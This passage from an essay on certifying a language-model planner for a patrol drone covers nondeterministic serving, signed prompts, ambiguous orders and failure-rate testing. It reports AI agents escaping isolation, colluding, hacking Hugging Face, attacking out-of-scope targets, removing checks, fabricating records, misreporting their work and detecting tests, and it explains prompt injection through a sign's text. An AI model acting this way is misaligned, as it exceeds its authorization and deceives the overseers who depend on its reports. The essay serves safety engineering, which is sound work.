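All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct. The lab then replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batch size had caused the differences.

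The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, with 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds and the repeatable version took 55. An improved routine cut the repeatable version's time to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the standard software took.

Different wording about Feynman doesn't show whether decisions change, but Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Detent*. They gave two models 1,319 school math problems at temperature zero while the server was lightly loaded, busy and overloaded. Qwen3-30B's text changed with the load on 790 problems, and its final answer changed on 33. Llama 3.1 70B's text changed on 484 and its final answer on 16. Accuracy barely changed, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A unit that checks only average accuracy would therefore miss that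 server load changed the answers to up to one problem in forty.

An onboard planner that handles one request at a time mostly avoids the problem, since its batch size never changes. The problem may still have affected its tests if the officers ran them on a shared server on the ground. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that a different GPU or software version can return different values, so the mission file should list the chip type next to the hash of the serving software.

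### What repeatable serving costs

Engineers have since worked on getting the same answers at a lower price. They have mainly tried these approaches:

- **Always add in the same order.** SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, offer this as an optional mode. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode cut throughput by 24% to 36% on large jobs. In another test, one request that needed a repeatable answer slowed all eleven requests in its batch, and the total fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its own routines make the cost of generating text negligible, though it concedes that very small batches may run slower.
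- **Keep the batch the same shape.** CoRun fills up batches to a fixed size, so the standard fast routines always divide the work in the same way. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the size and shape of the batch.
- **Check and redo.** The system in *LLM-42* writes at full speed, recomputes the tokens in blocks of fixed size, and discards everything after the first mismatch. With one protected request among eleven it reached 911 tokens per second. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

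Detent builds on the observation that many fast routines already give the same result for any batch. Results differ because the software switches between routines as the batch changes, so Detent fixes the values that control this choice before the server starts. Xin and colleagues report that each token then takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the modes built into vLLM and SGLang. These are the developers' own measurements, and Detent guarantees the same results only within one combination of model, hardware and settings.

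The scheduler and the cache, which stores text the model has already processed, have to be repeatable too, because, as *Vosti* (2026) points out, they determine what reaches the arithmetic routines. So anyone who claims an engine is repeatable has to show it for the whole engine. For one aircraft with its own computer, the slowdown now looks like a minor objection.

### Signing everything

Repeatable serving is a good argument for signatures. If the weights, the serving software, the settings, the seed and the whole input are fixed, the output is fixed too. In the formula a ~ P(action | w, s, p, x), one action then has probability 1. The officers could sign the hashes of w, s, p and x, and their signature would fix the behavior.

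This is correct for one exact input, and it is useful. An investigator with the saved inputs could rerun the patrol and get exactly the same plan. If the log contains "no vehicles crossed" and the rerun doesn't produce it, something other than the approved system wrote the log. Engineers can also repeat a fault until they understand it. And if the planner reports the ferry in simulation, it will do so every time it receives that input, so running it 100 times shows no more than running it once.

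However, most of x doesn't exist when the officers sign. They can fix the model and the mission file, but not the conditions on the river. A battery reading of 41% instead of 42% is a new input, as is a camera report with the ferry a few meters further on. One camera image contains far more than 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is cloud over the east bank. Even if the whole context consisted of only 20 such facts, there would be about a million different inputs, and testing them all at ten seconds each would take 121 days.

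The officers have therefore fixed a function without knowing most of its outputs. Their signature relies on SHA-256, another function whose outputs are mostly unknown in advance. It always gives the same fingerprint for the same file, and anyone can run it, but nobody can tell what fingerprint a new file will have without computing it.

A language model would be useless if, like a hash function, it gave an unrelated output after every small change to its input. Most small changes leave its decision alone, but neither the hash of the weights nor a repeatable engine shows which ones alter it. Physicists call a system chaotic if it follows fixed rules but tiny differences in its starting point grow large. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of this inside language models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic serving, says that disagreements about repeatability often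 come from different ideas of what counts as the input. After the flight, an investigator can treat everything the aircraft received as input, but the officers have to decide before most of that exists.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had agents built on four models answer questions by searching for and reading documents. In a small test at temperature zero, with 20 questions and five runs each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence of actions on every run of a question. Claude was right 85% of the time and Gemini 75%, the same as at a temperature of 0.7, where their actions varied.

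Fixing the seed also hides variation between runs, which is a warning sign of wrong answers. In Mehta's main test, each model answered 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time when the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, but only 41% to 65% of the time when they followed four or more, partly because those questions were harder. Consistency and correctness clearly go together on average in Mehta's data, although *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) calls them independent because an agent can fail the same way every time.

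If the planner always runs with one seed, its runs always agree, even when the model is almost evenly split between plans. The unit can instead run the planner with three different seeds, all listed in the signed file, and act only if the three plans agree. Each run is still repeatable. With a similar rule, three of the models Mehta tested reached 87% to 88% accuracy, a gain of 6 to 14 points, but they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro barely improved. The unit would also need to decide what the aircraft does when the plans disagree.

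### Twenty answers to one crisis

The best-known military measurement of this variation is *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024), though the models it tested are now several generations old. In it, five models read about a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and recommended what the US president should do. They answered in their own words, whereas earlier studies had let models choose from a list of actions.

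Each model answered the same prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers scored every pair of answers with BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, and subtracted the result from 1, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. The inconsistency score is the average over all 190 pairs. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 20 times for each model.

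The scores were first calibrated on ordinary texts altered in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. A score of 0.25 or more was taken as a sign of a difference in meaning. All five models varied far more than synonyms or rearranged sentences would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most.

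One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more military personnel for now. The second recommended spending $200 million on automated defense systems and allowing crews to use flares and sound cannons against militia boats. Both also recommended talks through the United Nations, so the study's summary that such answers share "few to no similarities" is a little strong for this pair, though a president would still receive quite different advice from each.

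When the team added an incident in which a US ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties, the answers became more consistent. The team suggests this is because a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable responses. If they are right, a narrow task like the river patrol should vary less than an open request for strategy.

The part of the study most relevant to the signed bundle used a temperature of zero. The team wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning, using synonyms and different sentence structures, and gave each one to four of the models. The answers varied about as much as answers to one identical prompt at a temperature of 0.2, or less for GPT-4. That was still more than the researchers expected between answers with the same meaning. So wording that shouldn't matter changed the advice even without a random draw. On the aircraft, two radio operators could describe the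 same ferry in different words and get different plans under one valid signature.

The study's abstract goes further and claims that equivalent prompts can cause more variation than temperature does. This claim rests on a second set of prompts, which changed the crisis, the countries or the model's role. The researchers assumed that these prompts called for the same decision, which is doubtful. They also acknowledge that they tested only one type of conflict and that four of their five models came from the same company.

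Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this design with models from 2025 or 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) comes closest, since it cites the 2024 result and tests reliability in its own scenarios. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), newer models led opposing states through simulated nuclear crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). Payne found a characteristic pattern in each, such as wishful thinking in GPT. Differences between models don't show how much one model varies between runs, so the better evidence on newer models comes from civilian agents.

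### How one early difference changes a patrol

Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then sent the same requests again to a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs had hardly any matching tokens before the second. The model reads its own earlier tokens as input, so once one token differs, it generates the rest of the answer from different input.

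In an agent, a difference in the text also changes what the agent does and observes. Suppose the planner is almost equally likely to search the north or the south bank first. In one run it goes north, reaches the ferry as the ferry is leaving, and writes "ferry carrying two trucks" in its notes. In another it goes south, uses more battery against the wind, reaches the ferry after the trucks have driven off, and writes "empty ferry, routine". Twenty minutes into the patrol, the two aircraft have different positions, notes and battery readings, and one of them may be about to turn back.

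This can happen without the random draw. Even with a perfectly repeatable planner, a gust of wind could put the aircraft over the south bank first.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured where such splits begin. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the newest from 2025, carried out 19 office tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1.0, using calendars, email and similar tools. The tools always returned the same result for the same request, so all the variation came from the models. About 60% of the first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps.

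The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The details they gave each tool varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69. Yagubyan found that these differences had no significant effect on success, because it rarely matters whether an agent searches for "Alice" or "alice". That finding probably doesn't apply to an aircraft's planner, which gives its tools heights and coordinates.

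Unclear instructions made the details even less consistent. Their consistency score was 0.52 on deliberately vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 on the others. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only four vague tasks.

Repeated runs of newer models appear to diverge later. In Mehta's test, runs of Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, had taken different actions by the second step on about half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions that commit an agent to a wrong path, whichever model it uses.

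Yagubyan recommends comparing an agent's first two tool calls with those of a reference run. This would find most of the splits between runs, but not necessarily the failures. Mehta found that agreement at the second step predicted a correct final answer little better than chance. An officer who watched only the first minutes of a patrol would therefore learn little about how it would end.

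## Situations and readings the approver did not foresee

The officers sign the finished mission file before the patrol begins. Suppose the camera software then sends the planner a 100-character description of the river every ten seconds for two hours. The planner receives 72,000 characters that the officers have not read, about 620 times the length of the mission file.

Small differences in this material can tip a close decision. A bigger problem arises when the material doesn't fit the file. The file may not cover what is happening on the river, or one of its words may have two sensible meanings. The planner may also treat text it comes across as a new order.

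### No line for ferries

Whoever wrote "Report vehicles that cross" was probably thinking of trucks at a ford. But a ferry with two trucks on deck might leave the north bank, lose its engine in midstream and drift toward the edge of zone 4. The planner could report the ferry, ignore it, descend to read the trucks' number plates, or follow it downstream. Only following it clearly violates a line in the file, and only once the ferry leaves the zone.

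So the planner needs a rule for cases the file doesn't cover. If it is allowed to do anything the file doesn't forbid, it could drop to 30 meters over people with rifles, but if it is allowed to do only what the file orders, it won't report a raft full of soldiers, because soldiers aren't vehicles. The officers presumably want the permissive rule for reports and the strict one for movements, and they can write that down: "Report anything unusual. Make no movement that this file does not call for." This helps, although the planner now has to decide what counts as unusual.

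They could also add a line about ferries, but the next patrol might then meet a pontoon bridge, or an amphibious truck that never uses the ford. A list covers only the cases its writer thought of, and the most troublesome cases are often ones that nobody thought of. A human scout would also have to decide what to do when the orders don't cover a case, though the officers usually know the scout.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, had this problem with its own instructions in 2026. AISI ran seven models on two simulated computer networks, 122 runs in total, with tasks such as finding a protected piece of data. Some agents took unsanctioned action against real systems outside the simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of these actions. According to OpenAI, the agents had open internet access but no explicit instructions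 on how they could and couldn't use it. AISI names this as a potential contributing cause.

Instructions can also be wrong about the situation. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests where the instructions described its model Claude as being in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Nobody had altered the instructions, so a signature on them would have verified. The patrol would have the same problem if its file described the south bank as empty on the day friendly engineers started work there.

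### One sentence, four missions

"Vehicle" can mean something with wheels or tracks, or it can include boats. "Cross" can mean reaching the other bank, or setting out for it. Together these give four different missions with identical bytes. Here is what each would report on one invented afternoon:

| What happens | Road vehicles that reach the far bank | Road vehicles that set out | Road vehicles and boats that reach the far bank | Road vehicles and boats that set out |
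|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ferry lands two trucks on the south bank | Report | Report | Report | Report |
| The ferry returns empty | – | – | Report | Report |
| A truck enters the ford and turns back | – | Report | – | Report |
| A rowing boat turns back in midstream | – | – | – | Report |
| Reports sent | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All four are reasonable. An officer who wants to know how many supplies have landed needs the first column, while one who suspects the enemy is testing the depth of the ford needs one of the columns that include the truck that turned back.

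The two officers who sign may each have a different column in mind, and their threshold signature will still be valid. They could find out whether they agree in five minutes by each writing down which of the four events they expect to hear about.

Definitions help too. "Vehicle: anything with wheels or tracks, including on a boat. Cross: enter the water from either bank." With these lines, the four columns reduce to one. Some cases are still unclear, such as whether a wheelbarrow is a vehicle, but they are odder and rarer. For a mission that dozens of aircraft will fly, writing definitions is probably the safety work that takes the least effort.

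Misreadings of this kind happened before language models. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* describes the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999. Lockheed Martin's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds, but NASA's navigation software expected newton-seconds. The units differ by a factor of about 4.4, and the mismatch caused the $328 million spacecraft to burn up in the atmosphere of Mars. A signature on the thrust data would have passed every check, since the numbers arrived exactly as Lockheed's program produced them. Engineers could establish afterwards what had gone wrong because both units have exact definitions, but the file doesn't define whether a ferry is a vehicle unless the officers add a definition.

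### Text that looks like an order

Later in the afternoon the camera picks up a board on the landing stage that reads "Ferry closed. All patrols report to south landing." The harbor master put it up for the river police. The camera software turns the board's message into text, which goes into the planner's context, and the planner may set a course for the south landing.

An attacker can put instructions in text that a model will read, which security engineers call prompt injection. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) illustrates the weakness with an office agent asked to summarize financial documents sent by email. The language model processes the user's request and the documents in the same way. If a document contains a command, nothing in the model's design reliably marks it as text to summarize instead of obey. Developers train models to resist such commands, which makes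 the failure less common but does not rule it out.

This can happen without an attacker, as in the case of the harbor master's board. A radio message meant for another aircraft or a leftover order in the planner's notes from Monday could have the same effect.

### Agents that went beyond their assignments

The best evidence on how recent models deal with such gaps comes from computer security tests. These tests involved no aircraft or signed prompts, and the testers had usually turned off protections that customers get.

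In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The ExploitGym test gave each agent a program on an isolated machine and asked it to break in and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that the company meant to keep apart managed to exchange messages. They then got onto the internet and looked for the answers in other companies' systems. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

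No one had directed them to do any of this. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) explained that the test is meant to measure the models' maximum ability, so the company had reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The monitors that check the models' written reasoning weren't running either. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an independent 91-page analysis, but it covers only part of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

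OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier routes the longer they worked. A patrol can also become impossible, for example if fog hides the river from everywhere inside the zone. Adding "If you cannot see the river, report this and return" to the mission lets the planner stop without completing the patrol.

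An agent can also mistake text that looks like an order for authorization. One agent had paused after reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real systems. A second agent, which had no authority to approve this, then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization and continued. Other agents saw the same messages and refused to take part.

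In September, AISI published a separate test in which every target was simulated. The models were assigned a security test with a limited scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside that scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. These were supply chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim relies on. AISI had switched off the classifiers that are supposed to block this activity.

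AISI then tightened the wording to limit the scope to a list of local components, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model justified its actions as not dangerous or not forbidden, which is the permissive rule for silence from the ferry example.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval and went ahead, in some cases after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. For the patrol, the instruction "ask the operator before descending" therefore also needs a line on what counts as an answer.

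AISI claims only that such behavior is possible outside a simulation, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this on a real network. The institute considers simulation awareness the main limitation of the test, because Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results may well be right, since the two tests put the models in different situations. A unit therefore can't look up whether a model stays within scope the way it looks up an aircraft's range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability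 across settings.

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but withheld it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes internal tests in which the model sometimes continued without asking the user for permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a model that keeps going when a task gets hard and one that stays within its authorization. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company admitting that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". Neither article gives a failure rate or describes the tasks, so the case mainly shows that a developer took the problem seriously enough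 to cancel a release.

OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to its system card, quoted in Zvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performs similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model does what people intend, but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A planner with that tendency could report "no vehicles crossed" without mentioning that trees had hidden the landing stage for an hour.

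As far as anyone has reported, nobody tampered with the original instructions in any of these cases, so if the testers had signed them, the signatures would still have verified.

### Signing what arrives after takeoff

If the trouble comes from material that arrives after the officers sign, the obvious answer is to sign that material too. The camera could sign each image, headquarters each radio message, and the planner each instruction it derives from the mission. The Schneier on Security essay recommends signing sensor data, and *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) works out the rest of the idea in detail.

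The design starts with the instructions an agent writes for itself or its tools. On the patrol, "Report vehicles that cross" might lead the planner to write "Descend and read the number plates". This derived instruction carries the text and signature of its parent (the instruction it came from) and of the root, which here is the officers' mission file. It also carries a policy that lists what is allowed and what is denied, and sets some limits. The agent signs the whole package.

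Software then works out the policy for the new instruction from the policies of its parent, of the tool and of the organization:

- It allows something only if all three allow it.
- It denies something if any of the three denies it.
- It uses the strictest version of each limit.

Suppose the officers' policy permits flight down to 80 meters, the autopilot maker's down to 60, and the air force's down to 120. The instruction to descend then has a floor of 120 meters, and any instruction the planner derives from it has a floor of 120 or higher.

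Rajagopalan and Rao prove four theorems about such chains. The main one is that permissions never grow from one instruction to the next. The proof takes two lines, because the overlap of two sets is never larger than either set. Whatever the officers deny stays denied, however many harmless-looking steps the planner strings together, because the list of denied things can only get longer. The software also rejects chains above a fixed length.

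They protect the context with a chain of hashes. After each event, the software computes

> new hash = SHA-256(old hash, signature on the request, result)

Inserting a forged radio message into the record or deleting the ferry report changes the hash at that point and every later one. A sequence number also stops anyone from replaying an old request. After the flight, an investigator with the stored inputs and the chain can show which inputs the planner received, in which order and from which key, which is much more useful than having a single hash of an input that no longer exists.

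The strongest point in favor of signature checks and policy rules is that they don't depend on recognizing suspicious wording. A filter that looks for known tricks can miss a new phrase. A forged order from headquarters fails the signature check however the enemy words it, unless the enemy has stolen a key. Under the policy rules, even a planner that has been tricked can't give a derived instruction more permission than the officers gave the original.

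In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao apply similar checks to every step at which an agent receives a prompt, uses a tool, reads data or updates its memory. They report that in their own tests, the system caught every violation across 174 cases and raised no false alarms. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform they built on.

Signed context would probably have helped with the GO message. The message would have been signed with another test agent's key, and software that accepts authorization only from an operator's key would have rejected it. Signing would not have helped with the reply telling Astra to use its best judgement, because that reply came from the proper source, the test's own software, and the model misread it.

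### Genuine inputs and unwanted actions

For a sensor, a valid signature means that the reading came from that sensor and is unaltered. A Schneier on Security essay lists the Boeing 737 MAX among its examples of failures. On that aircraft, faulty sensor data caused an automated system to push the nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed. If the sensor had signed its data, the faulty readings would have had valid signatures. The essay's other suggestion, comparing several independent sources, would have been more useful here.

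The camera has the same limit. It can sign a genuine picture of the harbor master's board or of one the enemy painted. The signature shows which camera took the picture, but not who wrote the words or whether they are true.

A text can also be accurate and unaltered but describe a different system. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the agents already had the hidden answer, through cheating, days before the break-in ended. But some had read the paper and code for ExploitGym and learned that the published scoring also checks whether an agent found the answer in the intended way. They kept attacking Hugging Face to find the intended solution. OpenAI's internal version of the scoring had no such check, so the extra effort gained them nothing. The paper and code were genuine, and signatures on them would have verified.

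Inherited policies don't close this gap either. Rajagopalan and Rao state that their method doesn't verify intent or prevent an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. A descent to 120 meters is within the limits, but it may still reveal to everyone on the ferry that they are being watched. The policies also apply only to actions the planner attempts. If the board leads the planner to conclude that the ferry is closed and stop looking at the landing stage, there is no forbidden action to block.

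For such cases, Rajagopalan and Rao suggest an optional check in which another language model scores how far a derived instruction has drifted from the root. They call this check advisory in one place, but elsewhere they list the resulting protection against reworded attacks as cryptographic. "Advisory" is the correct term, because the score for "Descend and read the number plates" against "Report vehicles that cross" depends on how the second model interprets "report", and the officers left open what that word includes.

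They also call policy writing the biggest limitation of their approach, because the software enforces whatever policy it receives, even an incomplete one. In *Authenticated Workflows*, a missing policy adds no restriction. If the air force never wrote down its 120-meter rule, the minimum height for the same descent would drop to the officers' 80 meters, and every signature would still verify.

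## Testing how widely the behavior varies before approving

The officers can't foresee everything the planner will meet on the river, but before they sign, they can fly it many times in a simulator and count how often it fails. This gives them a failure rate with a known margin of error, though it takes more flights than most people would guess.

### Setting up the test

The unit first fixes everything the behavior depends on, including the starting contents of the memory. In *RADE*, a proposal for judging deployed language models, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue for testing the whole system rather than its parts. They point out that a checking program with a good average score can still miss the few errors that lead to an irreversible action.

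Next, the officers should write down what counts as a failure. They should do this before the first flight, because they may be tempted to excuse a strange result after seeing it. The simulator tracks every truck's position, so a program can compare the planner's reports with what happened.

Abbas and colleagues warn that an average hides rare, serious errors among many harmless successes. They would set a separate limit for each severe kind of failure, so that good performance elsewhere can't make up for that failure. On the patrol, the officers might accept leaving the zone in at most 1 of 1,000 missions and missing a truck that crosses in at most 1 of 50. Abbas and colleagues also don't want the operator to set the limits alone, since looser limits make more systems look acceptable.

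The unit then needs to choose two sets of situations. It draws the first at random from the conditions it expects, based on records of weather and river traffic, and uses this set to estimate the failure rate. The second is a list of hard cases, such as the drifting ferry, the truck that turns back and the harbor master's board. The unit flies each of these many times. Because the mission file fixes the seed, the unit has to vary the wind, light and positions slightly each time.

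### How many clean flights are enough

Suppose the planner fails in a fraction p of missions. The chance that one flight is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent flights are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The officers want the value of p at which a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this p the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For more than about 30 flights it is close to 3/n.

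After 300 flights without a failure, the upper bound on the planner's failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But a planner that fails in 1% of missions would still complete 300 flights without a failure about one time in twenty, so the test can't confidently rule out that rate. If the true rate is 1% and the unit flies 200 missions, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%.

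| Clean flights in the test | Failure rate the test still allows | Chance of at least one failure in 200 missions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean flights. If each simulated patrol lasts two hours and the simulator runs in real time, that is 60,000 hours, or 25 days on 100 simulators, which is a lot of simulator time but possible. The 3,000 flights needed for the zone limit would take two and a half days.

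If some flights fail, the same reasoning gives a higher bound, about 1.6% for one failure in 300 flights and about 10% for five in 100. Rewording the mission file after a failure makes a new system, so the unit has to start the count again from zero rather than refly only the failed case.

The formula also assumes that the flights are independent. Suppose the unit has only ten situations and flies each one 30 times without a failure. Those 300 clean flights provide little evidence about an eleventh situation. For the share of situations in which the planner goes wrong, n is 10 and the bound is 26%. Kaplan found a milder form of this problem when he asked each test question in six different wordings. The answers to one question tended to agree, which made the variance of his comparisons up to three times as large. If the variance tripled here too, 300 flights would be equivalent to only 100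 independent ones.

### Comparing two versions

All of these numbers belong to the system the unit tested, so after an update the officers need to know how much has changed.

Abbas and colleagues propose a simple drift measure. Let g(x) be the choice a version makes in situation x, for example report, ignore, descend or turn back. Then

> D = the share of situations in which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

A change in choice can be an improvement, so D only identifies situations somebody should look at. It also misses changes within a choice. If the old version reported "ferry carrying two trucks" and the new one reports "empty ferry", D doesn't change because both chose to report. Abbas and colleagues therefore pair D with a separate check of whether the answers are correct. They also recommend using two sets of situations at each update, one that stays the same across versions and a new one with shifted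 conditions.

Part of D is noise. Kaplan notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured how often one ChatGPT version's answers changed when they asked it again, and got 2.8% and 7.0%. The unit should measure this noise by flying each version twice through the same situations with fresh seeds. Say the old and new planners choose differently in 12% of 500 situations, and that between its own two runs the old planner's choices differ in 7% and the new one's in 5%. Those two rates average 6%, so the update caused about 6 of the 12 points.

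The subtraction can hide a change that matters. Suppose the old planner reports the ferry in 95% of runs and the new one in 85%. Two runs, one from each version, differ 18.5% of the time. Two runs of the same version differ 17.5% of the time, averaged across the two versions. The subtraction leaves only 1 point, even though the new planner misses the ferry three times as often. The officers should also compare the failure rates directly.

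Small changes in the rate of rare failures are hard to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, and that detecting a change half as large takes four times as many. His measurements of one unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so the unit should run both versions on the same machine at the same time.

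### Predicting which cases got worse

Somebody has to review the changed decisions one by one, which could take longer than the flights. A quick way to flag the cases most likely to have become worse would help.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for a signal that would predict which answers get worse when a model is updated. They studied five updates within model families, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, and the larger change from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Each version answered multiple-choice, math and programming questions at temperature zero. Average accuracy rose in all six updates, by 4 to 29 percentage points, but some answers that had been right became wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

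They tested several signals, including:

- how confident a model is in its own answer
- how differently the two versions score the same text
- how far the model's internal representation of the text has moved

The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier math. Comparing the versions' scores helped most often on harder math and programming, but no signal was best for every task or every update. Combining signals rarely beat the best single one.

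Even the good results depend on knowing the right answers. On a large multiple-choice test, Sheng and Lu first counted only the questions that the old model had answered correctly. Given one question where the answer had got worse and one where it hadn't, the new model's confidence ranked the pair correctly 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Over all the questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%. The lower range is the relevant one for an aircraft in flight, because nobody on board knows the right answers.

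They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. The old model gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right, so this gave a clear gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases they discuss in detail.

The models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, none of them reasoned before answering, and the newest came out in April 2025. A signal that works for larger models or for flight planning may exist. Until somebody finds one, the unit should rerun the whole set after an update and use signals like these only to decide which results to read first.

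### Field conditions and opponents

The 3/n bound applies only to missions that resemble the test flights. Suppose 5% of real patrols meet thick fog, which the simulator never produced, and the planner fails in 40% of those. The real failure rate is then at least 2%, even if 30,000 test flights without a failure suggested it was below 0.01%.

Developers' tests can also miss failures in their own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that, when a limited group of the company's staff used it, failed in ways the tests before release hadn't captured. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, and then restored limited access. The unit could do the same by flying the first real patrols with an operator watching and turning each surprise into a new test situation.

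The planner's average performance is almost irrelevant against an opponent. If the planner goes wrong in one situation out of 10,000, an undisturbed patrol will rarely meet it, but an enemy who discovers that a certain painted board diverts the aircraft can put up that board every day. To test for this, the unit should give a few people time to try to break the planner. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes adversarial audits of this kind alongside fixed tests and monitoring. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the auditors are AI agents with a lot of computing power. They found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user.

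The 3/n formula doesn't apply to a search like this, because the testers choose their attempts deliberately. If they find nothing in ten days, the officers know only that finding something would take more time or better testers.

### Models that recognize a test

A model can also detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently because of them. Infobae reports OpenAI's view that stronger models more easily detect inconsistent replies from their tools, synthetic data, or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behavior. On the simulated river, the clues might be noise-free wind readings or the same three trucks on every ferry. The next generation of models may therefore recognize a simulation as artificial even if the current one does not.

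Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

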